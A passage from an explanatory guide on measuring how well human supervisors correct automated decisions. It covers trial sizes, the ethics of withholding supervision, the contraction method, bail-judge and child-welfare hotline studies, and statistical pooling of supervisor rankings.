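Suppose the shop does this, and supervision reduces the share of claims that end with a wrong decision from 1.0% to 0.7%, as in the running example. The number of claims needed in each group is approximately

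n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 7.85 comes from using the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, which means that a real effect of this size would give a significant result in four trials out of five. Here the formula gives

7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.00695) ÷ 0.003² = about 14,700 claims in each group

Somebody has to check all 29,400 claims, including the ones the supervisor never touched, which would take about 2,450 hours at five minutes each. If supervision reduced errors only from 1.0% to 0.85%, the shop would need about 64,000 claims in each group, more than it handles in a month. Randomising in batches of 50 similar claims, with the design effect of 3.45 from earlier, would raise the original 14,700 claims per group to about 51,000.

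A trial like this needs to be large because the supervisor acts on only 0.4% of claims. The other 99.6% turn out the same with or without her, but their errors still add noise to the comparison. If an organisation only wants to know the catch rate, it should re-check a random sample under normal supervision instead. Leaving cases unsupervised makes more sense when the outcome that matters is recorded automatically, such as money lost to fraud, because then nobody has to check thousands of files.

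Randomising only the intended interventions needs far fewer cases. When the supervisor presses the override button, the software records what she wants to do and then decides at random whether to carry it out. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that losses follow 75% of these cases if nobody acts and 10% if she does. A difference that large would probably show up with only about a dozen cases in each group. With all 400 of a month's interventions, the shop can also estimate the size of the benefit:

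| Interventions withheld | Interventions carried out | Reduction in losses (95% interval) | Errors left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 58 to 72 points | About 150 |
| 40 | 360 | 51 to 79 points | About 30 |

Withholding one intervention in ten makes the estimate less precise, but it leaves far fewer customers with a wrong decision. Smaller benefits take more cases to detect. The shop would need about 150 cases in each group to detect a fall in losses from 75% to 60%.

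The auditor should compare the groups as the software assigned them. If the supervisor notices that a reversal hasn't gone through and phones the warehouse to fix it, the claim still belongs in the withheld group. Moving it would bring back the selection that randomising was meant to remove, because she will probably chase the claims she thinks are most serious.

Like a replay of the logged interventions, this tells the auditor nothing about the 700 missed errors.

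### When withholding supervision is defensible

In the first and third designs, someone may suffer from an error that the organisation could have prevented. This is easiest to justify if the harm is reversible. A shop that wrongly refused a £30 refund can wait a week before correcting the error, so the customer still gets the money, but late. A car company can't randomly ignore a safety driver's attempt to brake, because the harm from the resulting collision may be irreversible.

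Who bears the loss also matters. If the software is about to overpay a customer by £5, the shop can let the payment through at its own expense. But a customer whose refund the software wrongly refuses hasn't agreed to pay for the shop's research, and even a week's delay can be serious for someone who needs the money for rent. The shop should therefore set a deadline for correcting every withheld case and exclude large claims.

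Another option is to randomise only doubtful cases. The supervisor could mark how sure she is before she acts, and the software would randomly withhold some of the interventions she isn't sure about. If half of those would have overridden a correct decision, withholding them spares some customers an unnecessary delay but leaves others with an error. The result applies only to doubtful interventions, though, and probably understates how much good she does overall.

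The law may rule out some trials. Darapaneni and colleagues note that legal regimes rely on human oversight as a safeguard, for example in the right to human intervention under EU data protection law and in the AI Act's oversight rules. A bank that switched off supervision for a random half of its loan applications could break these rules.

Ben-Michael and colleagues point out that randomising an aid avoids much of this difficulty, because a human still makes every decision. In Dane County, the researchers withheld only a printout, and Harvard's ethics board approved the experiment. A shop can also add something to its normal supervision, such as a second supervisor for a random half of its claims. No customer then gets less protection than usual, but the trial measures only what the second supervisor adds.

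### When supervisors know about the trial

Supervisors may work more carefully when they know they are being tested. This matters most when the trial leaves some cases unsupervised, because the extra care affects only the supervised group. If the refund supervisor catches 50% of errors during the trial instead of her usual 30%, supervision will appear to prevent 500 errors per 100,000 claims when it normally prevents 300.

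In a trial of an aid, the same supervisor usually handles both groups, so any extra care she takes should raise her catch rate in both. That makes a false difference between the groups less likely, but it can hide a real one, because a supervisor who already checks everything twice won't gain much from an alert. In a trial that withholds interventions, the supervisor chooses each case before the random draw, so she can't influence which group it joins. She may still become careless if she thinks her decisions often don't count, which is another reason to withhold only a few interventions.

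The shop could tell supervisors that it runs such trials without saying which claims are involved. It could also run them at a low rate for years, so that they become part of the job, like the fake weapons in airport X-rays.

Even if nobody minds being tested, behaviour can change as people get used to an aid. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 dealt with this. They separate four effects, which are easiest to see with invented catch rates for a new alert after three months:

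| Supervisor's experience | Catch rate |
|---|---|
| Has never had the alert | 30% |
| Gets it for the first time today | 45% |
| Has had it for three months | 35% |
| Had it until today, when the shop removed it | 25% |

The immediate effect is 45 − 30 = +15 points. The habituation effect is 35 − 45 = −10 points, perhaps because supervisors have started to ignore the alert. These add up to the global effect of +5 points, the shop's gain from giving everyone the alert permanently. The skilling effect is 25 − 30 = −5 points, because supervisors who came to rely on the alert do worse without it than they did before.

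If the shop randomises claim by claim, the same supervisors see some claims with the alert and some without. After three months, the shop would be comparing about 35% with 25%, and the alert would seem to add 10 points when it really adds 5. The bail trial could have a similar problem, since the same judge decided cases with and without the PSA. According to Wang and Baiocchi, a test on the trial data found no sign that earlier cases affected later ones, but the test may have been too weak to detect such an effect.

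Their solution is to randomise supervisors instead of cases. Some always have the aid, some never do, and the rest start or stop using it at different, randomly chosen times. This lets researchers estimate all four effects without the bias, though less precisely. Wang and Baiocchi tested the design mathematically and in simulations, assuming that the algorithm doesn't change during the trial. The design also needs a fair number of supervisors. A shop with only one supervisor could alternate months with and without the alert, but it would struggle to separate the alert's effect from her growing experience or a change in the claims.

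## Comparing supervisors and using accidental changes

A shop with several supervisors can compare them without running a trial if its software assigns claims without regard to their content. Suppose two supervisors each get a random half of the month's 100,000 refund decisions, and a re-check of their interventions shows that one caught 200 errors and the other 120. Both halves should contain about the same number of errors, so the second supervisor probably missed at least 80 or so. Her catch rate is therefore at most about 60%, whereas from her log alone it could have been as high as 100%.

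As with two supervisors who watch the same decisions, the auditor learns roughly the ratio of their catch rates but no minimum for either.

Rotas and queues often assign cases almost at random, creating what researchers call a natural experiment. A software fault or a policy change can create one too. Because nobody designed the split, researchers have to argue that it was as good as random.

### The contraction method

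*The Selective Labels Problem* introduced contraction, a method that uses differences in leniency between judges to compare them with a risk score. It starts with the most lenient judge because she releases the most people, so more outcomes can be observed for her cases.

Suppose a court randomly assigns 100 defendants each to a strict judge and a lenient one. The strict judge releases 70 and the lenient judge 90. To find out how the risk score would have done at the strict judge's release rate, a researcher takes three steps:

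1. Rank the 90 people whom the lenient judge released by their risk score.
2. Remove the 20 with the highest scores, which leaves 70.
3. Count how many of those 70 missed their court date.

| | Strict judge | Lenient judge | Lenient judge's cases after contraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 70 | 90 | 70 |
| Released and missed court | 12 | 18 | 8 |

The strict judge detained 20 more people than the lenient judge, and the strict judge's cases had 6 fewer missed court dates. Detaining the 20 people with the highest scores would have prevented 10 missed court dates. In this example, selecting people by score would have prevented more missed dates than the strict judge's choices did, and the researcher needs only outcomes that the court observed to make the comparison.

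The result only approximates how the score would perform on its own, because the 10 people whom the lenient judge detained stay detained throughout. Decisions based on the score alone might have released them and detained 10 others, which in the worst case would have led to 18 missed court dates instead of 8. The method therefore works best if one judge releases nearly everybody. That judge also needs many cases, since with 100 defendants each, the gap between 12 and 8 could easily be due to chance.

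A fraud desk could use contraction in the same way, starting from the supervisor who lets the most payments through. At the refund desk, interventions reveal the errors, so the auditor would start from the supervisor who investigates the most claims.

### Judges who overrule a risk score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed this idea into a method that uses every judge's cases. They studied bail decisions in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. Judges there receive a report that scores each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of a new arrest. The report also recommends release or detention, and it always recommends detention when the new-arrest score is 6. Judges can overrule the recommendation for any reason. They usually decide from the report before the hearing, which generally lasts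 less than five minutes.

The sample contains 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The court runs day and night with judges on a rota, so a defendant's judge depends largely on who is on duty. After adjustment for the shift and the period, different judges' defendants looked similar on the recorded facts.

Judges overrode, or decided against, 18% of the algorithm's recommendations. They detained 12% of the people it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. People who stayed in jail because they didn't pay bail count as detained.

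A judge might override the algorithm simply because she is more lenient, so counting the overrides that ended badly would not measure her skill. Angelova and colleagues instead compared the judge's misconduct rate (the share of released people who missed court or were arrested again) with the rate the algorithm would have had if it had released the same share of defendants. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does gets a difference of zero, however lenient she is.

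The algorithm would have released some people whom the judges detained, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. The researchers estimated this in four steps:

1. Take all defendants at or below a certain risk score.
2. For each judge, plot the share of this group that she released against the misconduct rate among those released.
3. Draw a straight line through the judges' points and extend it to a release rate of 100%.
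4. Repeat this for other scores, to cover the range of the judges' release rates.

If judges who released 80% of a group had a misconduct rate of 13%, and judges who released 90% had a rate of 14%, a line through those two points would reach 15% at full release. The algorithm would have had that rate if it had released everyone up to that score. The study's line for the whole population reached 14.7%.

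On average, misconduct rates were 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than they would have been under the algorithm. The researchers estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Angelova and colleagues report the same split in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies*.

They also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than if they had released the same share of people at random. This claim is much less certain, with a 95% interval of roughly 41% to 97%. It depends on the estimate that the misconduct rate would have been 14.7% if the court had released everyone, compared with 15.9% among the people judges released. These rates would mean that the detained people were on average less likely to commit misconduct than the released people. But the 14.7% could be wrong by about 2 points in either direction, which is enough to reverse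 that conclusion.

### What distinguished the better judges

To find out why some judges did better, Angelova and colleagues divided them into two groups. The better group consisted of every judge with less than a 90% chance of being worse than the algorithm, so it may include some who were in fact worse.

The better judges did not override the algorithm noticeably more or less often than the others. Experience, gender, race, political affiliation, a law degree and past work as a prosecutor were not clearly related to being in the better group. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in that group, but with eight characteristics tested, one result like that could be due to chance.

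Both groups used the facts available to the algorithm in much the same way. The researchers trained a model on those facts to predict each group's decisions, and the two groups' predicted decisions led to nearly identical misconduct rates. The better judges' real decisions were more accurate than their predicted ones, while the other judges' were less accurate. The difference therefore probably came from how the two groups used information that the algorithm didn't have.

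For example, the weaker judges were less willing to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though neither is a good predictor of misconduct. They were more willing than the better judges to release people charged with violence against an adult, which does predict misconduct. They also reacted more to dramatic events. After they handled the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges showed no clear change. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, and the better ones to mental health, drug use and financial resources.

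The better judges also ordered supervision and drug or alcohol conditions more often, while the others relied more on money bail. This could also explain part of the gap. If drug treatment stops people from offending, a judge who orders it will have a lower misconduct rate even if she is no better at choosing whom to release.

### What the comparison assumes

| Assumption | What goes wrong if it is false | Evidence from the bail study |
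|---|---|---|
| Cases reach judges as if at random | A judge with harder cases looks less skilled | Recorded facts were balanced, but unrecorded ones might not be |
| The line continues to full release | The algorithm's estimated misconduct rate is wrong, and so is every comparison with it | A more cautious method, which extends the line only as far as the most lenient judge, gives at least 87% instead of 90% |
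| Judges are trying to prevent the outcome that the researchers measure | A judge who tolerates missed court dates but prevents violence looks unskilled | Weighting misconduct by its social cost gives 91% |
| A judge affects misconduct only by choosing whom to release | A judge who orders useful treatment looks better at predicting risk | Earlier research found that money bail doesn't change misconduct, but this doesn't settle the effect of treatment or supervision |

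The estimate of how many judges did worse than the algorithm depends mostly on random assignment. Without it, and without assumptions about how detained people would have behaved, the data would show only that the share is between 0% and 98%.

Random assignment fails easily in supervision by exception, because supervisors may pick the claims they like from a shared list. A shop should compare all the claims the software assigned to each supervisor, including those she never opened. If it compares only the claims she chose to review, a supervisor who takes on the hardest ones will look worst.

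Like the judge in the Dane County trial, these judges had to decide every case, so the study doesn't test whether they would notice one that needs attention.

### When a fault shows staff the wrong score

A software fault at the Allegheny County child-maltreatment hotline accidentally showed workers false risk scores, something researchers could hardly do on purpose. In August 2016 the county gave workers a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20. If the score for a child's predicted risk of removal from home is at least 18, the tool flags the report, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

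Some database queries returned zeros by mistake, so the tool sometimes showed a score that was too low or too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what it should have shown. Here, a "wrong" score is one that differs from the recalculated score, although even a correctly calculated score can be wrong about a child.

Workers often made up for scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with around 30% of the others. After an investigation, the county offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests the workers had good reason to investigate.

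Workers also seemed to correct some errors in the other direction, since they investigated 66% of all flagged reports but only 57% of those flagged by mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues concluded that workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even if they needed approval to depart from it.

Two years later, the same researchers studied the fault again in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), accounting for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. They again found that workers compensated for scores that were too low. When the tool showed too low a score, the odds of an investigation were about 70% higher than for reports with the same recalculated score that the tool had shown correctly.

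But they also found a hint of automation bias when the tool flagged a report by mistake. Workers seemed more likely to investigate these reports than similar unflagged ones, and the investigations were less likely to lead to services or a reopened case. There were only 41 such reports, and the increase in investigations did not meet the researchers' threshold for statistical significance.

The two conclusions about mistaken flags differ mainly because the papers made different comparisons. The first paper compared mistaken flags with flagged reports in general, most of which probably involved more risk. The second compared them with unflagged reports that had the same recalculated risk. If workers investigated, for example, 45% of those unflagged reports, the 57% investigation rate for mistaken flags would still be lower than the 66% for all flags, so workers noticed something was wrong.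 But it would also be higher than 45%, so the flag still influenced them.

The fault wasn't random either, since Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict the error in a case's score from the details of the case. Reports with scores that were too low may have been riskier than their recalculated scores suggested, and workers may have investigated them for that reason without realising that the scores were wrong. The later outcomes support the view that these reports were riskier, but don't show that anyone spotted the fault.

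The workers had advantages that other supervisors may lack. They could hear the caller's account and look up the correct records themselves, and many had made these decisions before the tool existed. A refund supervisor who sees only the software's summary has no second source to check it against. Experience may also matter. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), which also used data from the hotline, found that senior workers investigated more reports than junior ones when the reports' characteristics and displayed scores were the same. This shows that senior workers were more cautious, but not necessarily more accurate.

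Other people have been worse at correcting errors that make a case look less serious. Fogliato and colleagues cite a study of sentencing in Maryland, where officials sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. For violent offences, judges became more lenient when the recommendation was mistakenly low, but tended to discount it when it was mistakenly high.

A worker whose decision departs from a score may have ignored the score rather than deliberately corrected it. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores. If a worker ignores a score of 10, she will make the same decision when a fault changes it to 8, and in the data she could look as if she had recognised the error.

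### When the recommendation changes but the score doesn't

People may also depart from a system less often because it has started to recommend a decision. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges already had access to risk predictions. In June 2011 the state added a recommendation not to set money bail for defendants with low or moderate predicted risk, but the way risk was calculated stayed the same.

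Albright compared the change in decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change for high-risk defendants, who got no such recommendation. The comparison assumes that nothing else affected the two groups differently at that time. Decisions not to set money bail rose by 50% for the low- and moderate-risk group.

The new policy also required judges to consider the predictions, which could explain part of this increase. Albright estimates that judges had already used them in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants close to the boundary between moderate and high risk. Judges also became about 15 percentage points more lenient towards people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, even though they could hardly have learned anything new about those people from the score.

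Albright's explanation is that a recommendation reduces the judge's liability, because if a released defendant commits a crime, some of the blame falls on whoever designed the recommendation. The results fit this explanation but don't measure the fear of blame directly.

The policy can change an auditor's count of overrides even if judges decide exactly as before. Suppose a judge sets money bail for 60 of 100 moderate-risk defendants. Before the policy, none of these decisions was an override, because there was no recommendation to depart from. If she makes the same decisions under the policy, the log will show 60 overrides. If she follows the Kentucky pattern, it might show 45. Neither count measures how many of her decisions were right.

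A refund shop could have the same problem if it changed the wording on a screen from "70% likely to be invalid" to "refuse". The supervisor may then let more refusals stand even though the software's accuracy hasn't changed. An auditor comparing her interventions before and after a software update should therefore check whether the wording changed too.

### Why rankings of individual supervisors are mostly noise

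When supervisors intervene rarely, managers have few cases from which to judge who is best. If 15 of a supervisor's 20 interventions prove correct on re-checking, her estimated precision is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 91%.

Chance alone can produce a convincing ranking of supervisors. Suppose 20 supervisors each intervene 20 times a month, and all have a true precision of 75%. In a typical month, the best will be right about 18 times (90%) and the worst about 11 times (55%). Next month, different people will probably be at the top and bottom. At the same significance level and power as before, the shop would need about 330 interventions from each supervisor to distinguish a true precision of 75% from one of 65%, which would take more than 16 months at 20 a month.

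Even then, the ranking would be of precision, and a supervisor with high precision can still miss almost every error.

Pooling reduces the noise by combining each supervisor's record with the average for the group:

pooled estimate = w × own result + (1 − w) × group average

w = variance of true skill ÷ (variance of true skill + variance due to chance)

Suppose the group's average precision is 65%, and the supervisors' true precision has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. With 20 interventions, chance adds a standard deviation of about 11 points, so w is about 0.36. The supervisor with 15 correct interventions out of 20 gets a pooled estimate of about 69% instead of 75%. If she had been right in 150 out of 200, the larger sample would give her own record more weight, with w at about 0.85 and the estimate at about 73%.

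The bail study needed pooling even though its judges had about 610 cases each on average. Angelova and colleagues describe the estimates for individual judges as generally too imprecise to identify how well each judge performed. The headline figure of 90% also depends on pooling. The share of judges whose unadjusted results were worse than the algorithm's was substantially smaller. Pooling raised that share because it pulled noisy results towards the group average, which was worse than the algorithm. A second pooling method gave 92%.

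Their estimates captured some lasting differences between judges. For 54 judges with enough cases, the researchers used the first half of each judge's cases to predict the second. Judges predicted to be 1 percentage point worse relative to the algorithm were on average 0.69 points worse in the second half (95% interval about 0.2 to 1.2).

Pooling assumes the supervisors belong to one group whose true skills cluster around an average, usually in a bell curve. If one of them is a former fraud investigator who really is right 95% of the time, pooling will make her look closer to average than she is. The shop could pool her with other former investigators instead, but if it employs only three, their average will be uncertain too.

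The simple formula also assumes that the number of interventions is unrelated to skill. A supervisor who acts only when she is sure may have few interventions because she is careful, and pooling will pull her estimate towards the average because she has so few. Pooling also cannot fix an unfair comparison. If one supervisor always works the night shift and gets the hardest claims, her results will be worse however many months of data the shop collects. The formula will also give a supervisor's own record too much weight if her interventions are clustered, for example if all 20 concern parcels from the same missing van.
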